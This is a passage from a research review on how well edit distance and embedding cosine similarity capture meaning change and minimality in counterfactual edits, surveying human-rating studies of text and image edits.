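These failures are real, but many of the tests confound change in meaning with amount of rewording. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. So when a reversal is closer to the original than a paraphrase is, the encoder may not capture the difference in meaning, or it may capture it but respond more strongly to the wording.

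*Sentence Smith* shows how much an encoder's accuracy can depend on how closely paraphrases match the original's wording. Li and colleagues applied the same five types of edit to sentences from two paraphrase collections. In the first, paraphrases reuse most of the original's words (an average word similarity of 0.9), and in the second they reword freely (0.4). On a score that combines two measures of accuracy, the encoder LaBSE got 0.97 with the first collection and 0.54 with the second, and distiluse-base-v2 fell from 0.95 to 0.44. The edits were no subtler in the second collection, and the main difference was that the paraphrases, which were the correct answers, looked less like the original.

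Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used a two-by-two design to separate wording from meaning. Lexical overlap was measured by the Jaccard index, the number of distinct tokens that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. With words as tokens, R has an overlap of 0.78 with the original hospital sentence and P has 0.31. The gap was wider in Frias's material, where natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06.

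The design gives each starting sentence four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite meaning with high or low overlap. For "Keep the vaccine in the fridge", they could be:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Store the vaccine in the fridge. | Refrigerate all doses. |
| Opposite meaning | Keep the vaccine outside the fridge. | Leave every dose at room temperature. |

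Both high-overlap sentences have a Jaccard index of 0.67 with the original, and both low-overlap sentences have an index of 0. The amount of shared wording therefore cannot explain a difference in cosine within a column.

Frias scored the encoders by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. If two same-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.9 and 0.7, and two opposite-meaning pairs have cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the same-meaning pair has the higher cosine in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect measure scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a measure that gets every comparison backwards scores 0.

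Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks: telling whether two hypotheses were the same, and telling whether a constraint survived rewriting. The naive comparison, which sets high-overlap opposites against low-overlap restatements, had an AUROC of 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five. Taken alone, this would suggest that embeddings get meaning backwards.

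The results were very different when Frias balanced the comparison by using only pairs with similar word overlap. The same encoders then scored between 0.440 and 0.815. Some were no better than guessing, but the two best, bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at separating complete reversals from paraphrases that kept just as much of the wording. In 29 of 36 comparisons with overlap held constant, reversals usually moved the vector further than same-meaning edits did.

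Wording still had the stronger effect. Every configuration scored at least 0.975 at distinguishing high overlap from low, whatever the meaning. But Frias had made the gap in overlap very wide, and with a narrower gap the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The study has only 80 pairs, with ten in each cell of the design for each task. Most of the separate results for high and low overlap are too uncertain to rule out chance, and even bge's best score of 0.90 has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1. A single language model wrote the sentences, mostly short software or clinical instructions. The labels follow from how Frias constructed each pair, with one annotator and no independent check so far. More data could easily change the exact figures, but the contrast between the naive and balanced results is too large to attribute to chance.

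Other datasets partly control for wording. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) has 1,000 pairs for each of six kinds of change, including synonyms, opposites and negations. All the pairs have high word overlap, so synonyms and opposites can be compared fairly, but the dataset has nothing like P. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares inserting a negation with inserting harmless words, and finds that only some encoders distinguish the two. This agrees with Frias that much depends on the encoder.

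A good encoder still leaves the problem of choosing a cosine threshold above which two texts count as having the same meaning. Frias compared the best threshold at high overlap with the best at low overlap for each encoder and task. The gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26, so a threshold that suits light edits is wrong for heavy rewording. Embeddings can encode the difference between a reversal and a paraphrase, but a single cosine threshold does not detect it.

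In a counterfactual search, cosine is therefore more trustworthy among candidates that change about the same amount of wording. A good encoder might correctly rank several one-word edits of the hospital sentence. Cosine is less trustworthy for choosing between R and P, because the candidate closer to the original in wording is further from it in meaning.

### What the vectors contain and what cosine uses

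An embedding can contain a distinction that barely affects cosine similarity. Suppose it has three numbers, for topic, for whether the statement is affirmative, and for style. The original is (10, 1, 0), its negation is (10, −1, 0), and a paraphrase in a different style is (10, 1, 3). The negation's cosine with the original is 0.98 and the paraphrase's is 0.96, even though the second number alone distinguishes the negation from the paraphrase. Multiplying that number by 5 in all three vectors lowers the negation's cosine to 0.60 and raises the paraphrase's to 0.97.

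The numbers in a real embedding have no labels, but a simple classifier can often find a combination of them that distinguishes one relation between words from another. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 pairs of words for each of several relations, including synonyms and opposites, and examined the internal vectors of three language models. Through most of each model, cosine similarity hardly distinguished the relations. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns how much weight to give each number in a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised opposites with an average accuracy of 0.91 across the model's layers and 0.98 at the best layer. Synonyms were harder, at 0.72 and 0.74. The test pairs used words that were absent from the training pairs, so the probe could not have memorised them, although prefixes such as "un-" may have helped it. The models were also general language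 models, not encoders with contrastive training.

Cao used the same idea to improve existing encoders without retraining them. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors. For each position *k*, Cao calculated how much more it added to the similarity with a paraphrase than to the similarity with a negation, and averaged this over a set of examples to get $\bar v_k$. Each position then received the weight

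$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}$$

where *a* controls how strongly the weights favour positions that respond to negation. With weights learned from simple negations, average accuracy on the test with two candidates rose from 77% to 82%. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point on a 100-point scale. On the harder test with three candidates, 200 training examples raised the average from 59% to 74%. The improvement is substantial, but it leaves many errors.

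Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found a related problem in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space. A search for "no dog" should rank photos without dogs above photos with them. CLIP got only 11% of such comparisons right, because the name of the object mattered far more than the "no". Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained, most of them to handle negation, scored no higher than 19%. The captions' vectors did contain a usable signal, since the difference between the vectors for "not X" and "X" ranked images correctly in about 70% of comparisons. Estimating the probability that the object was present and subtracting it from one raised the figure to 89%.

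But sometimes the right signal seems to be missing. For "neither A nor B", the part of CLIP's caption vector not accounted for by the two objects matched images containing them better than images without them, so strengthening that part could not help.

### The cost of training for sensitivity

Developers could also train the encoder itself to push reversals away. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents for a query. They trained four encoders on 100,000 examples from a collection of real search questions. They also trained a second version of each on a mixture where about a fifth of the examples were near-misses that paired a sentence with a negation, a swap of roles or attributes, or a reversed spatial relation.

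The second version was worse at retrieval in every case, as measured by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The score fell by 8% to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a fourth, GTE-ModernBERT-base, from 0.543 to 0.324. The second version moved negations and reversed spatial relations clearly further from the original, but the gain for swapped roles and attributes was less definite.

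Ralev and colleagues argue that such a trade-off follows from using a single vector and a single cosine. To keep texts on the same topic together, an encoder tends to represent a text as roughly the sum of its parts, and a sum is the same in any order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts, so their vectors tend to be close. Moving them apart uses some of the space that the encoder was using to group texts by topic.

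The argument implies some loss but not how much, and the training may account for much of the 40% drop. In the near-miss examples, the encoder had to keep the original close to an exact copy of itself, so these examples trained it to move small changes away but not to keep paraphrases close. A typical run also lasted only about four minutes. Cao's reweighting caused a much smaller drop, though on a different measure, and it leaves the original vectors available for retrieval.

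Poorer retrieval would not by itself be a problem when searching for counterfactuals. But an encoder that has become worse at matching differently worded texts on the same subject could place both P and R further from the original. It would then lose its main advantage over edit distance.

Ralev and colleagues recommend a second check after the cosine search, using a grid of cosines between every token in one text and every token in the other. Averaging each token's best match did not catch the near-misses, because after a swap of roles every token still has a close match somewhere in the other sentence. A small neural network trained to recognise patterns in the grid did much better, especially when the researchers trained it together with the encoder. It learned from pairs the researchers had already labelled as different in meaning, so a similar check for minimal change would need examples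 of which changes people regard as small.

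## How the distances compare with people's ratings of meaning and minimality

Single sentences can show that edit distance and embedding distance sometimes disagree with human judgement. To find out how often, researchers ask people to rate many edits and compare the ratings with the distances. In most of these studies people rated whether an edit kept the meaning, and in a few they rated whether it was minimal. A distance that is a good measure of how well an edit keeps the meaning can be a poor measure of how minimal it is, and vice versa.

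### How similar is similar enough

Morris and colleagues studied programs that attack text classifiers by swapping words for supposed synonyms. The programs use cosine similarity to reject swaps that change the meaning, but this check often failed. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten crowd workers rated each altered passage from 1 to 5 on whether it preserved the original meaning. Passages altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had wanted.

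They then looked for the cosine similarity at which people would agree that meaning was preserved. For single words, they sorted pairs into narrow bands of similarity and asked people whether replacing one word with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. They kept that word threshold, generated passages at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 passages per threshold. They chose a sentence threshold of 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved.

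The stricter thresholds, together with a grammar check, cut TextFooler's success rate on three review datasets from 85–93% to 5–14%. The grammar check accounted for very little of the drop. Most of the earlier successes had depended on swaps that the new thresholds ruled out.

People wanted more similarity than a cosine of 0.95, even though that value sounds nearly identical. Texts that share most of their words tend to have cosines close to 1, and on one of the collections the adjusted attack changed only about one word in nine. The cosines of acceptable and unacceptable edits therefore differ by only a few hundredths. Cosine also changes slowly at small angles, so these small differences understate the change in angle, which is about 11 degrees at 0.98 and about 18 at 0.95.

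A high threshold therefore does not prove that cosine ranks edits in the wrong order. But it is fragile, because a longer passage, heavier rewording or a different encoder could easily shift the score by 0.02.

The raters also disagreed a good deal, which the average ratings don't show. Even at the 0.98 threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten raters chose the most popular of the five answers.

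Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) followed up this work in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, using five annotators and a four-point scale. They concluded that up to 70% of the altered texts from attacks did not preserve the meaning. They attributed this to encoders that learn mainly from context, which puts opposites close together. Their own encoder averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data, such as reviews and expressions of emotion. After they discounted edits that people rejected, attacks using it succeeded 1.2 to 5.1 times as often as attacks using the older encoders. However, an encoder like this learns the distinctions in its labels, so training on restaurant reviews would not obviously teach it that 5 mg and 50 mg are very different doses.

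### Machine-edited sentences

A larger comparison seems at first to favour edit distance. In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) collected 14,400 judgements from six judges on sentences from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. Each question showed two edited versions of a sentence in context. Judges chose the version that better preserved the original's meaning in half the questions, and the version that looked more like a machine's work in the other half. On meaning, two judges agreed 82% of the time for abstracts and 87% for Reddit posts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

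Six programs made the edits. The last two columns show how often judges chose each program's version as the better match in meaning.

| Program | What it does | Abstracts | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Replaces one to three characters with lookalikes, such as 0 for O | 79% | 88% |
| AddCos | Replaces one word with a paraphrase | 74% | 64% |
| Charswap | Replaces one to three letters at random | 67% | 67% |
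| Machine translation | Translates into Portuguese and back | 55% | 57% |
| SCPN | Rewrites the sentence with a different structure | 17% | 18% |
| VAE | Rebuilds the sentence from a compressed vector | 7% | 6% |

Merkhofer and colleagues then used each automatic measure to pick the version closer to the original. Character edit distance matched the judges' choice in 82.7% of cases, slightly ahead of the cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings at 81.7%. The highest figure was 83.6%, for chrF, which counts the short character sequences that two texts share. There was little room for improvement, since on the questions that all six judges answered, the best single measure matched 85% of individual judgements and always giving the majority's answer would have matched 90%.

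As the table shows, this crude measure did so well because the three programs that make tiny edits mostly left the meaning intact, while SCPN and the VAE rewrote heavily and often produced nonsense. Small edits in this collection therefore usually made small changes in meaning, the reverse of the relation between R and P. The researchers noted that changing the digits in a scientific measurement can destroy its meaning without anyone noticing. But none of the six programs targets numbers, negations or the roles of people in a sentence, so the collection hardly tests the cases where edit distance fails.

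Holding the number of edits constant makes the test harder. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) replaced one, two or three words in French sentences and had people rate the similarity in meaning from 0 to 5. Over all 900 pairs, the ratings correlated at 0.59 with chrF and 0.42 with BLEU, a translation score based on shared sequences of words.

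Among the pairs with exactly one changed word, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.35. Word-level edit distance can't rank those pairs. Counting characters captures some of the difference between them, probably in part because a third of the edits only scrambled letters within a word, which readers forgive.

### Results with current models

Embedding models have improved greatly since those studies, but their scores still match people's ratings only moderately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people compare 90 pairs of chatbot responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. Three people rated each pair's overall similarity on a five-point scale. In a second round, they rated separately how similar the two responses were in meaning and in form, such as length and layout.

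| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whole response | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentence by sentence | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.54 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.53 |

Two word-overlap scores from the early 2000s matched people's ratings better than a recent embedding model applied in the usual way. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, and a single vector for a whole response seems to capture the topic better than the particular claims. The same model did better when Qiu and colleagues matched the responses one sentence at a time, so the problem may be more with compressing a long text into one vector than with the model. With 90 pairs, some of these differences could be due to chance. The pairs are also whole responses that often differ greatly, so the result may not apply to one-word edits.

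Form mattered to people as well. Their ratings of overall similarity correlated most strongly with ratings of meaning (a partial correlation of 0.71, controlling for form), but they also correlated with ratings of form when the researchers controlled for meaning (0.33). People may therefore see turning a paragraph into a bulleted list as a real change even if it keeps every fact. The embedding similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of form.

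Results from other kinds of text vary widely. *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of feedback on student essays, compares automatic scores with annotators' ratings of how similar two pieces of feedback are. The correlation with these ratings was below 0.1 for word-overlap scores and below 0.3 for small embedding models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only after the researchers began each text with a sentence identifying it as an instructor's feedback. They still considered this too low for reliable evaluation.

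For legal text, whether a measure scores too high or too low matters more than how well it correlates with people's ratings. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which examines whether simplified legal sentences keep their legal meaning, nearly all the automatic measures regularly scored simplifications higher than people did. This is worse than rejecting some good simplifications, because a score that is too high can let through a sentence that changes someone's rights. The same kind of error would make R dangerous in a hospital.

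Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge changes in meaning. *PTEB* (2025), a test of embedding models on paraphrased text, sensibly chooses its judge by checking how well candidate models reproduce human similarity ratings. In *perturber*, a Llama model judged whether reworded questions kept their meaning, and its judgements correlated much more closely with cosine similarity (rank correlation 0.57) than with edit distance. This is weak evidence about people, though, because the language model and the encoder could easily make the same errors.

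### Direct ratings of minimality

In Dycke and Gurevych's study, checkers judged 79.4% of the edits to research papers to be minimal. They also judged whether each edit damaged the paper's soundness, and agreed with each other far more about minimality (0.57) than about damage to soundness (0.20). So people can apply a definition of minimality fairly consistently when given one.

One of these edits changed a single character, lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. Others added a new claim to a conclusion, which takes many more characters. Both kinds could count as minimal if they changed nothing unrelated to the paper's soundness. But the checkers answered only yes or no, so their answers can't show whether a distance ranks two minimal edits in the right order.

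Research on rewriting stories provides comparative ratings. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task, in which a program changes a story's ending to fit a changed earlier event, with as few edits as possible. For example, a five-sentence story begins with Pierre deciding to be a vampire for Halloween, and he gets a black cape. If he had decided to be a werewolf, the cape would no longer make sense, so the program has to revise the ending.

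In *Back to the Future* (2020), crowd workers judged whether rewritten endings fitted the new situation and how far they were minimal edits of the old ones. One program, Recon+CF, copied the original ending word for word in 84% of cases. When workers compared it with the researchers' own program, DeLorean, they preferred Recon+CF on minimality in 85% of cases and DeLorean in 1%. On fit with the new situation, they preferred DeLorean in 23% and Recon+CF in 7%, and called the rest a tie.

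The workers were right on both questions, since leaving the ending unchanged is the smallest possible edit, but an unchanged ending does not complete the task.

In *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) asked graduate students to make similar comparisons for a program called EDUCAT. The students found its edits more minimal than DeLorean's in 64% of cases and less minimal in 9%. They found human rewrites more minimal than EDUCAT's in 44% and less minimal in 16%. Average BLEU scores put the three in the same order, at 65 for people, 44 for EDUCAT and 24 for DeLorean. This is fairly good evidence that word overlap matches people's judgements of minimality, at least when the differences are large. The evidence is weaker for individual edits, because these are averages over many stories and the raters' agreement was only fair (0.345, where 1 is perfect).

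How small an edit can be also depends on the change requested. In *PASTA* (2022), people rated rewritten stories from 0 (an entirely new story) to 4 (a minimal revision). The paper describes a constant trade-off between a high rating and an acceptable story, because a new fact about one character may require changes in several places. A rewrite with many edits can therefore be the smallest that works.

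### Keeping the meaning and changing it minimally

A counterfactual is supposed to change something, but any measure of sameness scores an unchanged text highest. Chen and colleagues' results show how badly this can mislead. The researchers scored each new ending against three endings that people had written for the same changed story. The last column comes from EntScore, a classifier trained to recognise whether an ending follows from the new situation. All scores are out of 100.

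| Source of the ending | BLEU | BERTScore | EntScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon+CF (mostly copies) | 76 | 80 | 18 |
| EDUCAT | 44 | 74 | 32 |
| GPT-2, with no access to the old ending | 1 | 47 | 54 |
| A fourth human writer | 65 | 79 | 81 |

The program that mostly copied the old ending scored higher than a person who did the task properly on both BLEU and the embedding-based BERTScore. Correct rewrites keep most of the original words, so a copy resembles them closely and loses only a few points for omitting the one change that mattered. The person scored far higher than the program on EntScore, although that metric was trained on human rewrites of other stories and may score such rewrites a little too high. The correlation with people's ratings of how well an ending fitted the new situation was 0.26 for BLEU, 0.33 for BERTScore and 0.47 for EntScore. A combination of EntScore and BLEU had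 the highest correlation, at 0.50.

A search for a counterfactual explanation partly avoids this problem because it accepts only inputs that change the model's answer, which rules out exact copies. The choice among the remaining candidates still matters. A search using a distance that perfectly matched people's ratings of meaning would favour edits that preserve the meaning but reverse the model's answer, which is what TextFooler looks for. Such edits are good at exposing faults, as P did in the screening example. But a pharmacist who wants to know how the model responds to a real change of dose needs R, which this distance would place far from the original.

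Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, propose a correction for story rewriting. Let *M* be any similarity score, *x* the original text, *y* the rewrite that we want and *ŷ* the text that the program produces. Their delta score is

$$\Delta_M=M(\hat y,y)-M(\hat y,x)$$

which is positive only if the output is closer to the wanted rewrite than to the original. To see how it works, take normalised word-level edit distance as the basis of *M*, and suppose that the program's task is to turn the hospital sentence into R.

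| Output | Similarity to R | Similarity to original | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, unchanged | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| R | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "The patient received fifty milligrams of the medicine from the pharmacist." | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Similarity to R alone ranks the useless copy far above the third output, which has the right dose in different words. The delta score reverses that order. But a sentence about football would also get a delta of 0, because it is equally far from both texts. Girard and Piccardi therefore also use an adjusted score, which adds back the similarity to the wanted rewrite. The adjusted scores are 1.10 for R, 0.80 for the copy and 0.18 for the reworded version, so the copy again ranks above the reworded version. They themselves use BARTScore as *M*, which uses a language model to estimate how likely one text is given another. It tolerates rewording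 better than edit distance does, which should reduce the problem.

Both scores also work only if someone has already written the desired rewrite. Story collections include such rewrites, but a program searching for a counterfactual explanation has only the original text and the model's answer.

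## The changes people make themselves

People can judge how small a change is by rating someone else's edit or by making the change themselves. If people try to change little but their edits are large by some distance measure, that measure probably doesn't match their idea of a small change. A well-known experiment with images found such large edits, but people's edits to text are fairly small by the usual count of words changed.

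### Correcting misread images

Delaney and colleagues trained one neural network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise quick doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Both were right at least 97% of the time. The researchers took 50 digits and 30 doodles that the networks had mislabelled, and asked people to edit them in a simple drawing program. A participant might see a 5 that the network had labelled as a 3. On the screen, the researchers explained the mistake and asked for changes that would "help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Participants could draw, erase or start again.

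Forty-two people edited the digits. Half received the instruction above, and the other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed". Five more people edited the doodles and were not asked to keep their changes small.

Four algorithms edited the same images. Min-Edit, the method of Wachter and colleagues, looks for the nearest image that gets the right label. CEM-PN and VLK also look for a nearby image but penalise images that look unlike the training data. VLK also moves the image towards a prototype, a typical member of the target class. Revise changes a compressed description of the image and rebuilds the whole picture from it, so it can change much of the image at once.

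The researchers measured the size of each edit using the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels) and the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both measures. Revise's edits were larger than people's by L1 and about the same size by L2. The results for the doodles were similar, although Revise often failed to produce an answer for them.

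People who were asked for the smallest possible changes made significantly smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK.

The participants drew in what was missing from the doodles. For example, they added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom. Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK instead changed a few pixels, too slightly for anyone to see. The participants also completed a pizza that was unfinished because the original artists had only 20 seconds for each drawing.

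Rotor blades cover many pixels, so adding them is a large edit by pixel distance. But they are a single part of a helicopter, and a person could fairly describe the change as adding one thing.

Delaney and colleagues also tested how well each edited image fitted its correct class. They ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its confidence in the label. They also trained a very simple classifier on the edited images alone. The table gives its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of the same kind of classifier trained on prototypes.

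| Source of the edits | Confidence, digits | Confidence, doodles | Relative accuracy, digits | Relative accuracy, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 43% | 41% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43% | 41% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49% | 46% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% | 49% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50% | 56% |

People's edits did best in every column, though VLK nearly matched them on one. The gap in confidence is less impressive than it looks, because an algorithm that stops as soon as the label changes will leave the network unsure. People came last on another measure, how closely an image's pixels resemble those of real images, where Revise scored 0.32, VLK 0.08 and people 0.06.

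Finally, the researchers compared the edited images with prototypes of the correct class. For each image, they calculated how the network's weights would change if it learned from that image, then took the cosine between the changes for the edit and the prototype. People's edits were the most similar to prototypes for both digits and doodles, even compared with edits by VLK, which aims for a prototype. This measure is based only on the network's weights, and the researchers did not ask people how typical the images looked.

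### How much of this comes from the design

Delaney and colleagues concluded that people do not "minimally edit" images when they give counterfactual explanations. Several features of the experiment make that conclusion less general than it sounds.

The instruction matters most. The researchers regarded the task as explanation, but participants could easily have seen it as repair, because they were helping a program to get the label right. It therefore made sense to leave a margin for error, just as someone helping a postman read a smudged 5 would redraw it clearly rather than look for the faintest mark that might be enough.

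Each 5 really was a 5, which also encouraged participants to repair the images. They only had to turn a bad example of a class into a better one, which is almost the same as moving it towards a prototype, so the results on prototypes are not very surprising. In most counterfactual explanations of a correct decision, the changed case differs in a way that would justify a different answer, as when the loan applicant earns more. The results may therefore not hold for other kinds of counterfactual.

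People and algorithms also had different information. Min-Edit can check the network's answer after each edit and stop as soon as the answer changes. Participants had to make the smallest changes needed, but the drawing program apparently gave them no such feedback, so they had to guess how much was enough. They also worked with a pen and an eraser, which are poor tools for making hundreds of pixels very slightly darker. Their larger edits therefore don't prove that they would have rejected smaller ones that worked.

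Each digit had 42 human edits but only one from each algorithm, so the researchers averaged the human edits into a single image. Averaging can't explain why people's edits came out larger. The average image is never further from the original than the separate edits are on average, and it can be closer, so if anything averaging reduced the measured difference. Suppose that two people each darken four blank pixels from 0 to 1, in different places. Each edit has an L1 distance of 4 and an L2 distance of 2. Their average has eight half-dark pixels, with an L1 distance of 4 but an L2 distance of only 1.4.

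Averaging the drawings may, however, have exaggerated how typical the edits were. A blend of 42 redrawn fives loses each person's quirks and probably looks more like a standard 5 than many of the individual drawings. The average also hides differences between people, so a few participants could have made very few edits without affecting the result much.

All the participants were computer science students at one university, which limits how widely the result applies. They may have known that programs learn best from clear examples, which would have encouraged large edits, or that tiny changes can fool a network, which would have encouraged small ones. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

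The doodle experiment was a pilot with only five people, who were not told to change as little as possible. It supports the digit results on what people do by default, but it can't show what they do when they try to edit minimally. The helicopter example comes from this pilot, so it is best treated as an illustration.

The experiment still supports a narrower claim, that pixel distance poorly describes what people try to keep small when they correct an image. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people look for minimal differences in meaning rather than in pixels. This fits the rotor blades well, although the experiment did not count how many meaningful parts each person changed. The published version also proposes that people and algorithms differ because they have different "explanation goals", which fits the concern about the instructions.

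Researchers who build test data have relied on a similar idea of minimal change. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked specialists to make small changes to test examples that would change the correct answer. One task pairs two photographs with a sentence, such as "there are more dogs on the left than on the right". If the left photograph has two dogs and the right has one, the annotator can make the sentence false by replacing the right photograph with one that shows two dogs. Most people would understand why the researchers call this a minimal change in a concrete aspect of the image, even though nearly every pixel on that side changes.

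Their formal definition counts an example as nearby if a distance *d*(*x*, *x′*) is below some limit. But they never chose a formula for *d* in their text experiments, because they found experts' judgement more useful.

### Revising film reviews

Film reviews are a better test than misread digits in one respect, because the editor has to change what the text says, not just make it clearer. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, two crowd workers separately revised each review to reverse its verdict and were told to avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews. In pilot runs, each revision took about five minutes.

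The workers used several kinds of small edits to reverse a review's sentiment. Some replaced the describing words, so a "captivating" drama became a "mind numbing" one. Some changed the rating, for example from 3 stars to 8. Others kept the praise but cast doubt on it. A world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic", and quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" made a compliment sarcastic. Most of these edits change only the reviewer's opinion of the film, not its plot or cast.

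The workers also seem to have found the words that mattered. When the researchers deleted the edited words from the original reviews and trained classifiers on what was left, a simple classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80% to 58%. The accuracy of BERT, a stronger classifier, fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the workers weren't rewriting at random, though it doesn't prove that every change was necessary.

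They rarely agreed on where to edit, though. The researchers measured the overlap between the positions that different workers changed using the Jaccard index, where 1 means identical positions. The average was 0.26. It was 0.42 for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 0.16 for the longest ones, which offer more places to make the same point. Two people can therefore both follow an instruction to change little and produce quite different texts.

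Gardner and colleagues had three specialists revise many of the same reviews, also with small changes. One disappointed reviewer had been "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end. The revision changed these phrases to "extremely amused" and "quite happy" and left the other 33 words the same. In a check on at least 100 reviews and their revised versions, people identified the right verdict for 94% of the originals and 94% of the revisions.

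### How people's edits compare with a search

The specialists' reviews allow a direct comparison with MiCE, which Ross and colleagues built to make minimal edits. MiCE first trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text. During training, MiCE hides the words that most influence the classifier, and the editor learns to restore them from the surrounding text and the label.

To change a classifier's prediction for a review, MiCE again hides the most influential words and gives the editor the opposite label. The editor then proposes 15 ways of filling the gaps. A binary search sets the share of words to hide, up to 55%. It starts near the middle of that range, then hides fewer words if the prediction changed and more if it did not. If no proposal changes the prediction, MiCE keeps the three most promising texts and edits them again, for at most three rounds.

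Ross and colleagues compared the specialists' edits with MiCE's on 76 reviews where the specialists' edits had also changed the classifier's prediction. The average edit distance, as a fraction of the original's length, was 0.149 for people and 0.179 for MiCE. People changed slightly less text than MiCE, a program designed to change as little as possible, whereas the reverse was true for images.

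MiCE's edits were similar in size to people's, but it changed only about 30% of the original words that people changed. Kalyvas and colleagues make a related comparison by measuring what share of a language model's edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence for the label. They do not penalise a model for leaving some of the evidence unchanged, because doing so would reward larger edits. This is sensible if there are several good ways to make a small change, as the disagreement between crowd workers suggests.

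The contrast with images arises partly because words are harder to search than pixels. A program can darken a whole picture imperceptibly, but to change a review it has to replace whole words, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits are not strictly minimal, since part of an edit may be enough by itself. A better search might find smaller edits than people make.

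MiCE sometimes changes a classifier's prediction without changing how a person would judge the text. In one warmly positive review, it changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. This edit is useful because it shows how heavily the classifier relies on ratings, but a person would still call the review positive. In a review of a sports film, by contrast, a crowd worker who changed the rating from 3 stars to 8 also turned one of the "worst" scenes into one of the "wildest". Ross and colleagues note that their edits explain a classifier and so need not resemble human ones.

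*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared more methods on 488 film reviews, using both the crowd workers' revisions and the specialists'. GBDA is a program for attacking classifiers, CREST hides words and fills in the gaps much as MiCE does, and LLAMA-2 is a general language model given a simple prompt with one example. The distances are in tokens and cover only the edits that changed the classifier's prediction.

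| Source of the edits | Average edit distance | Edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 25.0 | 85% |
| Specialists | 29.3 | 81% |
| MiCE | 38.5 | 100% |
| GBDA | 46.1 | 97% |
| CREST | 70.5 | 71% |
| LLAMA-2 | 73.9 | 70% |

Both groups of people made smaller edits than any of the programs. They had no access to the classifier, which probably explains why 15% to 19% of their edits failed to change its prediction. MiCE and GBDA could test their edits against it and almost always succeeded. LLAMA-2 is now an old model, so its score is not a reliable indication of how current language models would perform.

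People did not always make the fewest edits. On a collection of short sentence pairs, where the task was to change whether one sentence followed from the other, crowd workers made an average of 4.1 token edits and CREST made 3.5. But CREST changed the classifier's answer in only 39% of cases, compared with 75% for the crowd workers.

Both groups were supposed to change little, but the specialists changed about 17% more than the crowd workers. Over all the reviews, including those where the verdict did not change, the specialists' versions were on average 28 edits from the originals and the crowd workers' versions were 24. The two groups also made different edits. Their versions were 39 edits apart, compared with a maximum of 52 or 53 if they had made completely separate changes. Nguyen and colleagues call the two sets of edits highly similar, and they are closer to each other than either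 is to any program's edits. Still, each group's versions were closer to the originals than to the other group's.

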